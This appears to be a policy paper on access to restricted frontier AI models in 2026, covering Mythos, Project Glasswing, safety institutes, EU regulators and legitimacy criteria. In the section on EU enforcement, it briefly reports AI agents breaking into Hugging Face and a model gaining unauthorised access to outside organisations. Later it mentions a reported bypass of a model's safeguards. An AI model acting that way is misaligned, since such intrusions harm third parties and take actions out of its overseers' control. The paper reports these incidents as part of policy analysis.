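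Critics have some grounds for doubting the panel's independence. The United Nations (2026) describes its members as independent of any government, company or institution, but Wang Jian founded Alibaba Cloud and Silvio Savarese has been chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, also led the International AI Safety Report, which the panel cites for several of its main findings. These ties don't show that the panel is biased, since much of the world's expertise in frontier AI is inside companies. A group with American, Chinese, Russian and Iranian members would also be hard for one government to steer. The panel's choice of sources on Mythos is a more concrete problem than its members' careers.

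### AISI and Mythos 5.1

The UK's AISI needs developers' consent to test their models before release, and in September 2026 it lost Anthropic's consent for about a month. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time. Anthropic had announced that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to bring in others.

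On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and because the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners.

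Several later accounts, including *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), present the request as the cause of Anthropic's decision. The order of events is less clear, since journalists knew about the withheld model two weeks before they knew about the request. Officials may have asked earlier than Politico's report suggests, which would fit Anthropic's announcement, or Anthropic may have guessed what they wanted.

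The security argument justifies a short American lead, because if a model can break into power stations, the government has reason to check its own stations before more people see the results. The argument is much weaker for keeping AISI out until after the release, because AISI could have found dangers that the American testers missed. The official said that reviewing models before other countries did was "our policy with every new frontier model", but AISI had tested earlier Anthropic models before they came out. Both can be true only if the policy used to let the British test after the Americans but still before release.

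The administration reversed its position in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on a report in the Telegraph, says American developers can again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Butcher credits private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. By Butcher's account, the restored access also covers models from Google DeepMind, so the British government apparently needed Washington's agreement to test models from a company with its headquarters in London.

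The reversal lets developers share models with AISI but still does not require them to. AISI has kept testing strong models since then, and in December it compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with systems including Mythos 5 and two newer OpenAI models. Those results do not show whether AISI had access to Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November.

This case gives the clearest support to the claim that restriction withholds evidence, although the American request was the main reason AISI was shut out. The restriction made the exclusion last longer. If Anthropic had planned to sell Mythos 5.1 to the public, AISI would have had to wait only until release day, when it could have opened an ordinary account. But Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations, so AISI still had no access after the release.

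The loss also affected governments outside Britain. In April, they could use AISI's results to check what Anthropic wrote about its own model. When Mythos 5.1 came out, nobody outside the United States could check Anthropic's claims about it. CAISI and AISI belong to the same network, but the network does not require one member's government to let another member test models.

### What the EU demanded and what it obtained

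The AI Office used its new powers on OpenAI and Anthropic within about ten weeks. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office sent both companies requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The requests concerned the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. The companies had already disclosed some documents voluntarily, but the Office had judged them insufficient.

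In mid-October the Office was still requesting information, the mildest of its powers. It can go on to evaluate a model itself, demand changes and impose fines. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disputed whether the AI Act covered the incidents.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has no power to regulate Anthropic and got access to Mythos 5 in September by negotiation. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who credited "constructive engagement" with the company and added that OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Headlines about "the EU" getting Mythos tend to blur the distinction between ENISA and the AI Office. ENISA can use the model to look for flaws, but that does not give the AI Office the documents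 or the access to internals that it would need to judge whether Anthropic is obeying the law.

ENISA's three-month wait also took up about 13 of the 21 weeks in which Mythos 5 was ahead of any model an attacker could download. Mythos 5 came out in early June, and the comparable Kimi K3.1 Pro became downloadable in early November.

Restricting access by country could also reduce the AI Office's formal power, which is a more serious effect than delay. The AI Act applies to developers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. When Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, it could have argued that the model was not on that market and that the Office had no authority over it. This would not necessarily be evasion, since any company that sells nothing in Europe has fewer duties there. But European hospitals and banks could still suffer if somebody misused or stole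 such a model. The argument that a model is outside the EU market becomes much weaker once its developer gives European partners access. A good test of the Office's power will be whether it demands, and gets, an evaluation of a model that only vetted partners can use.

Legal power does not give a regulator all the information it needs, either. Martino Lena argues that the Office enforces rules whose key terms the companies still partly define. A developer decides what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and it does not have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public list of such choices, so that the Office could compare them without dictating them. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

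### How much access each body would need

"Access" can mean anything from a chat window to the model's internal workings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine the first two into three levels:

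- **AL1.** Evaluators send prompts and read the outputs ("black-box" access), and the developer tells them very little. This may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model.
- **AL2.** Evaluators also see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words ("grey-box" access), and receive substantial information. This suits a model with a significant jump in capability.
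- **AL3.** Evaluators can examine the internals fully and retrain the model ("white-box" access), and receive comprehensive information. This suits a step change in capability, or a case where the result will decide whether the developer releases the model.

More access mainly reduces false negatives, in which evaluators miss a dangerous ability that the model has. More time with the model also helps prevent them. Evaluators may get less than a week or more than 20 working days, and AISI had under a week with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers also need to know whether partners are using a newer version than the one being tested, as happened with Mythos Preview. Disclosing this places almost no burden on the developer.

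| Body | What it has to find out | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Whether the published evidence is sound, and what is missing | The developer's internal test results in confidence, and the reports of independent testers |
| UN Global Dialogue | What governments should discuss | A public summary |
| AISI and other institutes | What the model can do | AL2 for a large jump, AL3 for a step change such as Mythos Preview, with at least 20 working days before release |
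| EU AI Office | Whether the developer complies, and whether the model should stay on the market | Documents first, then AL2, with AL3 where the result could block a release |
| ENISA | Whether European systems have flaws the model can find | The same access as a vetted partner |

The table's assignments are judgements based on Charnock and colleagues' descriptions of when each level fits. The UN panel does not appear to need any access to the model. Its 40 members work in dozens of countries, few of them could run an AL3 evaluation, and each extra person with that access adds to the risk of a leak. If the panel could see a developer's full test results alongside AISI's, it could judge the evidence properly without holding anything an attacker would want to steal.

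Evaluators with AL3 access could learn how to bypass a model's filters or help someone steal its weights. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk with temporary accounts, audit trails, reading rooms and interfaces that let evaluators inspect a model's internals without receiving its weights. Some of these tools are still cumbersome. The access levels also don't specify whom to trust, and governments disagree about that much more than about technical safeguards such as audit trails.

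### Clubs, silence and precedent

A supplier club would replace an international body if governments stopped bringing that body questions they used to bring. That did not happen in 2026, because no international body had ever decided who got a dangerous model. The closest thing to a club is the American arrangement in which officials and developers choose early users together. Its existence may make it harder for an international body to take on that role later. The Financial Stability Board shows how a body can adapt. Its chair had to ask Anthropic for a briefing, so the board relied on the company's expertise, but it could still gather finance officials from the G20 to hear the briefing.

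There is little sign that governments with access became less outspoken. The day after the press reported that AISI had regained access, Narayan was due to give a speech warning that the laboratories could not be left to regulate themselves. The AI Office's requests to Anthropic became public about five weeks after ENISA received Mythos 5. However, Narayan lobbied mostly in private over Britain's complaint about access.

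The developers, which both need the administration's goodwill for their next launch, were more guarded, at least towards their own government. OpenAI objected publicly in June when officials limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. But in September neither company would comment on the request to exclude AISI, and Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) cites a Politico report that neither objected to it.

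If selective access discourages governments from criticising a supplier, the effect is more likely to appear in a small country with one bank in a programme, which has more to lose than Britain or the EU. A researcher could compare the countries that gained their first partner in June with similar countries that gained none, and see whether the first group began to vote or speak differently at the UN. One year of meetings is too little to show a pattern.

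The evidence on precedent is stronger and comes from European rules. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they match best practice to AL1, the lowest level. Common practice among companies therefore helps set the code's standard. If they all give testers a chat window and five days, a company that does the same can argue that it has met the standard.

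Letting developers alone choose their users has not become accepted practice, however. The White House insisted on a say in the decision within two months of Glasswing's launch. Other developers copied Anthropic's restricted release but not its terms, and the restricted releases by Z.ai and Google lasted about two weeks. The UN panel wrote that controls on access were increasingly a matter of international policy.

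### Could restriction leave international bodies stronger?

The UN panel has no regulatory power to lose, and its mandate under Resolution 79/325 is the same as it was before Glasswing. But the panel exists to provide knowledge that others rely on, and it can lose that role without any change to its legal powers. A finance minister who wants to know what Mythos can do will learn more from AISI or a bank in the programme than from a UN report that repeats Anthropic's announcement. The AI Office does have regulatory power, and restricting access by country could put some models outside its reach.

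The second reply, that restriction gives states time to agree, is weak mainly because the time is too short. Mythos Preview's head start lasted five to seven months. The UN took about ten months to get from its resolution to the panel's preliminary report, and the full report is not due until 2027. Governments met in Geneva during the head start but did not agree on a common rule for access to restricted models before open-weight models caught up. A head start can give maintainers enough time to fix a browser, but a treaty takes much longer. Restriction could therefore help states reach one only if developers repeated it for each new generation of models and the states kept negotiating in between.

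Exclusion seems to increase governments' demands, though not always for common rules. Hungary, for example, sought access by proposing teams inside the laboratories. Butcher reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised at the UN to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards. He made the pledge during the dispute over AISI, but it concerned AI safety in general, so it is only weak evidence that exclusion was the reason.

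When Britain and the EU lost access, each negotiated for itself. Narayan got AISI's access back, and the Commission got Mythos 5 for ENISA, but neither deal gave anything to a third country. One would expect this of a government with influence, and it suggests a problem for the reply. The states best placed to demand common rules can also most easily obtain an exception, and once they have one, they have less reason to keep pressing for those rules.

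### Restriction, rivalry and weak mandates

Much of the weakness that critics attribute to restricted access predates it. In 2025 the General Assembly gave the panel no power to demand evidence, and AISI has tested models with developers' consent since 2023. The United States was also hostile to international oversight of AI before any of these programmes made news. It refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A year later, it was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members, while 117 voted in favour. Kommersant reports that President Trump has since said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

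We can isolate the effect of restricting access by imagining each event of 2026 with a public model instead of the restricted one.

| Event | If the model had been public | Older or separate causes |
|---|---|---|
| The UN panel relied on Anthropic's account of Mythos | Many outsiders could have checked it by July | No power to demand data; few states able to test; AISI's results left out |
| AISI missed Mythos 5.1 | It would have missed the early tests, but could have started on release day | Voluntary testing; the American request |
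| ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5 | No wait, except during the June export order | The order lasted 18 days of about 93 |
| The AI Office found voluntary documents insufficient | Probably the same | Companies control their own records; the act's reach is in dispute |
| The United States opposed the UN panel | The same | Opposition to UN oversight since before Glasswing |

Restricting access had its largest independent effect on ENISA, which would have had Mythos 5 within weeks if the public had, though the US government may share the blame because its officials had opposed wider access to Mythos in the spring. The restriction also prolonged AISI's exclusion and weakened the UN panel's evidence, but it did not cause the AI Office's trouble with company documents.

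The comparison leaves out that if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, not only the panel and AISI but also criminals would have learned more about it. An international body has good reason to want better evidence about a dangerous model, but wider release is a risky way to get it. Giving a few qualified testers AL2 or AL3 access would provide most of the same knowledge while keeping the restriction on everyone else.

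## Criteria for legitimate restriction, applied to real programmes

Giving testers more access to a restricted model would help governments learn more about it, but would not settle whether the developer had the right to choose the model's users. Political theorists have long studied a similar problem with bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund, whose decisions affect people who never voted for them.

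### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) proposes a standard for such bodies. It defines legitimacy as the right to rule. An institution has this right if it is morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and if others have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whether or not they like a particular rule. Someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has this kind of reason.

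The criteria set a standard below full justice because people disagree about what justice requires, and because if everyone withheld support from imperfect institutions, there would be none left to improve.

Buchanan and Keohane also don't think the consent of states is enough to make an institution legitimate. Many governments violate their citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on, and a weak state that would suffer badly outside the WTO has little choice but to join. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states. They add four further requirements because democracies tend to neglect foreigners and no worldwide electorate exists that could consent for everyone.

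To be minimally morally acceptable, an institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least disputed human rights, such as the right to physical security. None of the 2026 access programmes is known to have failed this requirement. A programme would fail it by knowingly giving access to a security service that used the model to hunt down dissidents.

Comparative benefit means the institution provides something people could not otherwise get. Its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and switching to it would not be too difficult. For a vetted partner programme, the alternatives include a public release with safeguards and the same programme run by someone else.

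Institutional integrity means that an institution's conduct matches its own procedures and declared goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed enforcement for countries with rich and powerful patrons. A developer would fail in the same way if it promised to give access to those who protect the most people and then gave it to its best customers.

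The last requirement is openness to informed criticism. Outsiders often cannot check whether an institution meets the other three, because insiders hold the information. The institution must therefore justify its controversial decisions in public, in time for critics to respond, and let outsiders challenge whom it answers to. The World Bank, for example, has traditionally been very accountable, but to its biggest donors. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car, so the buyer can reasonably assume that something is wrong.

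They treat acceptability, benefit and integrity as cumulative, so an institution that satisfies more of them, more fully, has a stronger claim to legitimacy. In extraordinary circumstances, they allow an institution to fall short on one or two of the three if there is no feasible alternative, doing without it would be bad enough, and it has the resources and the will to correct the shortfall.

### Participation, results and process

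*Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) distinguishes two ways to justify a democratic government's decisions. Input legitimacy comes from participation, and people have a duty to comply because the decision expresses their own preferences. A decision has output legitimacy when it serves people's common interest by solving problems they could not solve alone. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds "throughput", the quality of the process that connects participation to results, including its transparency, accountability and openness to consultation.

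Scharpf also explains why foreigners may have a complaint even when a government has decided properly at home. The German central bank's interest-rate policy could affect unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised it. An access decision made in San Francisco or Washington can likewise affect a bank in Lisbon. Although American voters can authorise their government to protect Americans first, they cannot give it authority over the Portuguese.

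A company has no electorate, so its most natural defence is that its decision worked. The best evidence that Project Glasswing worked comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which has the comparison group that Anthropic's own figures lacked. Mosk compared the flaws disclosed by partner firms with those disclosed by technology firms, mostly Chinese, that Anthropic's terms had barred before the programme began. Relative to the barred firms, partners' monthly disclosures more than doubled, rising by about 36 per firm, and partners took no longer to fix reported flaws. The share of partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

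The rise in disclosures is impressive, but the fall in the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited does not show that attackers succeeded less often. Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws, and if that number stays the same while firms disclose more than twice as many flaws, the share falls by more than half. The figures do show that the extra disclosures did not bring extra attacks, which was a real risk.

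Mosk also does not measure the benefit of the restriction itself. The study compares firms that had the model with firms that did not, but comparative benefit depends on how both groups would have done under another arrangement. Partners might have found just as many flaws if everyone had received a version with safeguards.

One of Mosk's findings does bear on the firms left out. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, had no access to the model and now competed with partners' teams. After the launch, those who had worked only on partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Some excluded companies therefore received more outside help, though a hospital that offers no rewards would probably have received little.

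### How far these standards fit a company

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply directly to companies, though they are not legally binding. Under them, a company should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses, and try to prevent those directly linked to its products through its business relationships. It should assess likely harms, act on what it finds, track whether the action works, and report on it. People it harms should have an accessible, predictable and transparent way to complain.

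The Principles give better guidance on whom to refuse than on whom to serve. A developer contributes to abuse if it gives police a tool knowing they will use it against journalists. But the Principles do not oblige a company to sell, and a developer that turns down a hospital does not cause a later attack on it by somebody else. The developer bears more responsibility if the attacker used its own model, perhaps through a dishonest partner. It should then help reduce the danger it created, but it could do this by paying for repairs instead of granting access.

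Buchanan and Keohane's standard needs more adaptation because they wrote it for institutions that issue rules to states and claim authority over them. Anthropic makes rules only for its own users, and a refused applicant can go elsewhere. For ordinary software, that would be enough reason not to apply the standard. It is a much weaker reason when no equivalent product exists and the decision changes the risk to people who are not customers.

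Scholars have extended such standards before. *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (Bernstein, 2015) cites a body of work that applies them to private and mixed public-private schemes. Keohane later adapted the 2006 standard to places that lack both strong government and a genuine democratic public. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) argues that AI companies are becoming "de facto gatekeepers" for strategically important technology, and that their commercial incentives may conflict with public goals.

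A reasonable adaptation is to require more justification for a restriction when outsiders have more at stake, and less when they have substitutes. Anthropic had to give the public more justification in April, when nobody could download a model close to Mythos Preview, than it will have to give if an outside test shows that an open-weight model builds exploits equally well.

### The governance-gap argument

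In 2026, critics of Project Glasswing argued that it had exposed a gap in governance. By choosing the users of Mythos Preview, Anthropic decided who could prepare for a new kind of attack. It had no agreed criteria for this choice and was accountable to nobody for the result. A company making such a choice needs a rule for choosing users, and the critics' main claim is that any workable rule requires political choices that no private firm is entitled to make.

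A company with a rule that access should strengthen democracies must decide which countries count as democracies, what to do when two factions both claim to be the government, and when an ally has become too authoritarian to keep its access. It must also plan for the possibility that a powerful autocracy pressures a smaller state to share the model.

Even under a narrower rule, such as serving credible defenders first, someone has to decide what makes a defender credible and whose safety comes first. An American company may think first of the firms that protect American consumers, while citizens of a smaller country may think first of their national cybersecurity agency. The critics conclude that a democratically accountable body should set the criteria and supervise the decisions. Toh and Jain similarly put regulators, not developers, in charge of their access tiers.

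Any decision Anthropic made about access to the model, including withholding it, would have benefited some people and harmed others. If Anthropic had released it to everyone, it would have helped attackers, and keeping it to itself would have left thousands of flaws open for longer. This is a good reason for Anthropic to have acted before governments agreed. But it only justifies making a decision, and Anthropic could have made the same decision while publishing its reasons and inviting challenges.

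Defenders of Anthropic can also say that owners may decline to sell. Buchanan and Keohane give this some support when they warn against "duty dumping", which means assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Anthropic did not owe every government a copy of its best model. But it also gave some banks and software companies an advantage over others. It defended this choice as serving everyone's security, so it can fairly be judged by that standard.

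The strongest defence is that an emergency permits provisional action. In April no public body was ready to choose partners, and attackers might have had a similar model within months. Anthropic also said it wanted to widen access, which suggests some willingness to correct the programme's faults. All three of Buchanan and Keohane's conditions for an exception were plausibly met. However, the exception lasts only while those conditions hold, and with every month Anthropic had more time to write rules and find an independent reviewer for its choices.

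The critics are therefore right that a company should not decide alone for long, but they have not shown that a public decision-maker would do better. In June the US government took over part of the decision, and its process was less open than Anthropic's. An elected government has a stronger claim to authority over its citizens than a company does, but it must still give reasons for its decisions.

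### Eight criteria

The theories and the argument about Glasswing support eight criteria, which apply to companies and governments alike.

| Criterion | Test | Document that would prove it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated danger | Have outsiders confirmed that the model adds something serious to what attackers already have? | An independent test report | Minimum |
| Least restrictive means | Would a narrower limit have prevented the same harm? | A memorandum comparing the options | Degree |
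| Published rules | Can applicants tell beforehand whether they are likely to qualify? | Dated criteria and a list of accepted evidence | Minimum |
| Equal treatment of like applicants | Do applicants with similar risks and needs get the same answer, whatever their country or fame? | Approval and refusal rates by country, size and tier | Degree |
| Reasons and appeal | Do refused applicants learn why, and can someone new reconsider? | Refusal letters and a record of appeals | Minimum |
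| Separation from commercial and diplomatic favour | Do salespeople, investors and diplomats stay out of individual decisions? | A conflict-of-interest policy and a log of contacts | Degree |
| Outside review | Can someone independent examine the decisions and publish what they find? | The reviewer's report | Degree |
| Expiry | Does the restriction end on a known date unless new evidence justifies renewing it? | A dated notice, with any renewal and its reasons | Minimum |

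The tests for danger and least restrictive means come from comparative benefit, because a restriction leaves people worse off than the alternative if it prevents no harm or goes further than necessary to prevent it. Integrity requires published rules, since nobody can check whether a company follows a procedure it has not announced. It also requires equal treatment and decisions free of favouritism, as the example of the International Monetary Fund shows. The requirements to give reasons, allow appeals and accept outside review follow from openness to criticism and from the Guiding Principles, which call for a way to complain. The requirement that restrictions expire follows from the exception for emergencies, which is only temporary.

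*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) offers a useful template for the memorandum on least restrictive means. The memorandum should state the period the decision covers, list the groups affected, and estimate each group's chance of getting the capability with and without the restriction. It should also give the evidence for these estimates and the conditions for reopening the decision. A developer that wrote this down would find it harder to justify a restriction that mainly delays honest users.

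Four of the conditions are minimums because a programme that lacks one cannot make up for it elsewhere. If the danger is not real, there is no reason to exclude anyone. Without rules, reasons and an end date, a refused applicant cannot show that the decision was wrong or know how long it will last. These three are also easy to provide. The other four conditions are matters of degree because no programme can satisfy them perfectly. For instance, two applicants are never exactly alike, and a reviewer may have to keep some findings secret. A gross failure on one of these four could still disqualify a programme, as it would if a company refused every applicant of one religion.

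### Four programmes compared

The verdicts below are for Glasswing on 7 April, the US trusted partner list on 26 June, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP) and OpenAI's Daybreak in early December. The US list is the annex to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's second letter, which let named organisations use Mythos 5. The verdict is "not met" when a criterion requires publication and nobody has published anything, and "unknown" when a criterion concerns conduct that outsiders cannot see.

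| Criterion | Glasswing at launch | CVP | Daybreak | US trusted partner list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated danger | Met: working exploits, and AISI confirmed the model's abilities that month | Partly met: AISI has tested Mythos 5, but a downloadable model matches it on simulated networks | Met: two OpenAI models captured a simulated network that defeated the best downloadable model | Partly met: the model was dangerous, but officials did not show why vetted foreign users were |
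| Least restrictive means | Partly met: Anthropic said safeguards were inadequate, but gave no figures and withheld everyday uses too | Partly met: the public can use filtered models, but no figures on honest work blocked | Partly met: as for the CVP | Not met: US institutions only, with no exception for allies |
| Published rules | Not met: named partners, but no rule for choosing them | Met: lists of accepted evidence, though vaguer for the top tier | Partly met: broad factors, but no list of accepted evidence | Not met: no published criteria |
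| Equal treatment | Unknown: over 40 members unnamed, and no record of refusals | Partly met: one set of rules, but former Glasswing members go to the top tier | Not met: assured approval for verified US public bodies, but not for foreign ones | Not met: foreign partners lost access regardless of vetting |
| Reasons and appeal | Not met: no procedure announced | Partly met: applicants can reapply after seven days, but have no independent appeal | Not met: no promise of reasons, and no published appeal | Not met: no published way to challenge exclusion |
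| Separation from favour | Unknown: no published conflict policy | Unknown: no published conflict policy | Partly met: a purchase does not guarantee access, but US public bodies have an advantage | Unknown: no published account of individual choices |
| Outside review | Not met: outsiders tested the model, not the selection | Partly met: the US government helps review the top tier, but publishes no findings | Not met: outsiders test the models, not the admissions | Not met: no independent review of the choices |
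| Expiry | Not met: no end date | Not met: no end date | Not met: no end date | Partly met: it lasted four days, but with no announced end date |

Glasswing's clearest strength is the evidence of danger, which grew after the launch. Mosk reports that CAISI gave Mythos Preview a score of 57.2 on ExploitBench. Anthropic's best public model at the time scored 38.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. This is official support for the claim that Mythos Preview was far ahead at building exploits.

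The programme was much weaker on choosing users. At launch, Anthropic invited open-source maintainers to apply through an existing scheme but described no way for banks, hospitals or governments to apply. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. They would belong on almost any list of companies that maintain critical software, so their selection isn't evidence of favouritism. But a company that gives business partners early access to a scarce product should publish how it keeps access decisions separate from its business with them.

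The CVP corrected several of these faults but created a new one. New applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do in the tier below. Anthropic announced that existing Glasswing members would move to Specialized Access, but did not say in the announcement whether they would have to meet the same requirements. Anthropic may have good evidence about these members after six months of use, and it could remove the doubt by publishing how it reviewed them.

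OpenAI has an integrity problem. It launched its scheme on the principle that verified identity and objective criteria should decide access, but it now also weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is a matter of judgement and favours well-known organisations. It also says that some individuals may get Daybreak Red as an exception, although individuals cannot apply for it. Either practice might be sensible, but neither fits the original principle well.

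The US list did worst on openness. It reportedly covered more than 100 US institutions (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Axios reports that the Commerce Department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the model would reach the wrong users, and that Lutnick judged the safeguards appropriate (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fatimah noted that it was unclear which companies officials would select (*US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, complained that "No one knows how these companies are picked" (Hiru News, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*).

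Semafor adds that American officials were worried about partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This valid security concern might have justified removing that company or asking it for more safeguards, but it does not explain why the list did not include a British bank or the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Members of Congress could not find the standards either. On 18 June, House members asked the Commerce Department what criteria and level of evidence it had used (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). On 3 August, five senators were still asking for public standards, a role for independent experts, a way for companies to rebut or appeal a decision, and criteria for lifting restrictions (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The senators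 accepted that the administration might have been responding to real dangers.

Outsiders should sometimes count an "unknown" against a programme. Nobody could expect Glasswing to publish refusal figures on its first day, but the CVP's operators have had two months to publish a conflict-of-interest policy, which is a short document. By Buchanan and Keohane's reasoning, the longer such information is missing, the more reasonable it is to count its absence against the programme.

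### Changing the weight on speed and participation

A balanced rule could be that a programme passes if it at least partly meets all four minimum conditions, needs repair if it misses one, and fails if it misses two or more.

People who put more weight on speed would relax this rule in an emergency. If the danger is fully demonstrated, they might give a programme 60 days to supply its rules, reasons and end date. People who put more weight on participation would tighten the rule by also requiring a programme to fully meet the four criteria that help outsiders understand and contest decisions: published rules, equal treatment, reasons and appeal, and outside review.

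| Programme | Balanced | More weight on speed | More weight on participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing at launch | Fails: no rules, appeal or end date | Passes for 60 days | Fails |
| CVP | Needs repair: no end date | Needs repair | Fails: also lacks fully equal treatment, an independent appeal and full outside review |
| Daybreak | Fails: no appeal or end date | Fails | Fails |
| US trusted partner list | Fails: no rules or appeal | Undecided: depends on unpublished evidence | Fails |

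Giving weight to speed justifies Glasswing, but only for a short time. Mosk notes that launch partners were already using the model in March, so the 60 days would have run out by the end of May. Anthropic did not publish full rules for access to its Mythos models until 6 October. Writing the rules need not have delayed the programme, because Anthropic's staff could have written the criteria while the first partners worked.

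The US list's rating changes from failing to undecided because the government may have had evidence it did not publish. Officials faced an emergency only if the reported way to bypass Fable's safeguards helped users build exploits, and whether it did is still disputed.

The need for speed does not exempt the CVP or Daybreak, which are now established programmes, from the ordinary conditions. If either company claimed a new emergency with each stronger model, it would never have to meet those conditions, because it releases models so often.

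The weight given to participation changes only the verdict on the CVP. Anthropic could repair much of the damage by publishing its refusal rates and letting someone independent hear appeals. Giving people in excluded countries a real part in the decision would be harder, because even perfect rules and appeals mainly serve those who apply. None of the four programmes gives a say to patients whose hospital never applied.

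The most debatable condition is expiry. Without it, the CVP would pass the balanced test and Daybreak would need only an appeal. Someone might argue that exploit-building tools should always require vetting, as explosives do in many countries, and this may well be right for some capabilities. But permanent licensing requirements for explosives rest on laws that legislators can amend and courts can interpret, while Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite their own terms. A company can meet the expiry condition by setting a date on which it must justify the restriction again, and it may renew the restriction as often as the evidence allows.

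## Sharing the decision beyond the developer

A developer can publish its rules, hear appeals and set an end date, and still decide alone who gets its model. Governments have shared decisions about dangerous technology before, and four of their methods resemble current proposals for AI: a club of suppliers, a bargain that rewards poorer states for cooperating, an independent gatekeeper and an international inspectorate. States could also reduce their dependence on American developers by building models together. These arrangements differ in who decides, who is bound, what excluded countries receive, how they would detect cheating, and how fast they can act. Speed matters because the head start from Claude Mythos Preview lasted only five to seven months.

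### A supplier club

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year to agree on common export rules, which they published in 1978. The 48 members of their group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), export items on a "trigger list" only if the buyer lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check how it uses them. Since 1992, members have generally required buyers outside the five recognised nuclear powers to accept those checks on all their nuclear material.

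The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) decides by consensus. Its guidelines are not legally binding, so each government enforces them through its own export laws. Members also tell one another when they refuse certain sales, which makes it harder for a suspect buyer to get the goods from another supplier. AI developers could likewise tell one another when they refuse applicants they suspect of planning attacks, but they would have to offer an appeal. Otherwise, one company's mistake could shut an honest security firm out of every restricted model.

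The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gives its members an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and developing countries outside the NSG have long cited it against the suppliers' restrictions. The treaty does not oblige anyone to sell them a particular reactor, but suppliers at least have to answer the argument. A hospital or small state that is refused access to defensive AI has no comparable treaty right to cite.

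In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) made an exception for India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and did not accept checks on all its nuclear material. The United States wanted to trade with India and pressed reluctant members to agree. India promised to separate its civil and military sites, open the civil ones to inspection and continue its pause on testing. Supporters could argue that this brought more reactors under inspection, but India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation, got the exemption largely because the most powerful member wanted it. Members of a similar group for AI would also be tempted to make exceptions for countries favored by their most powerful member.

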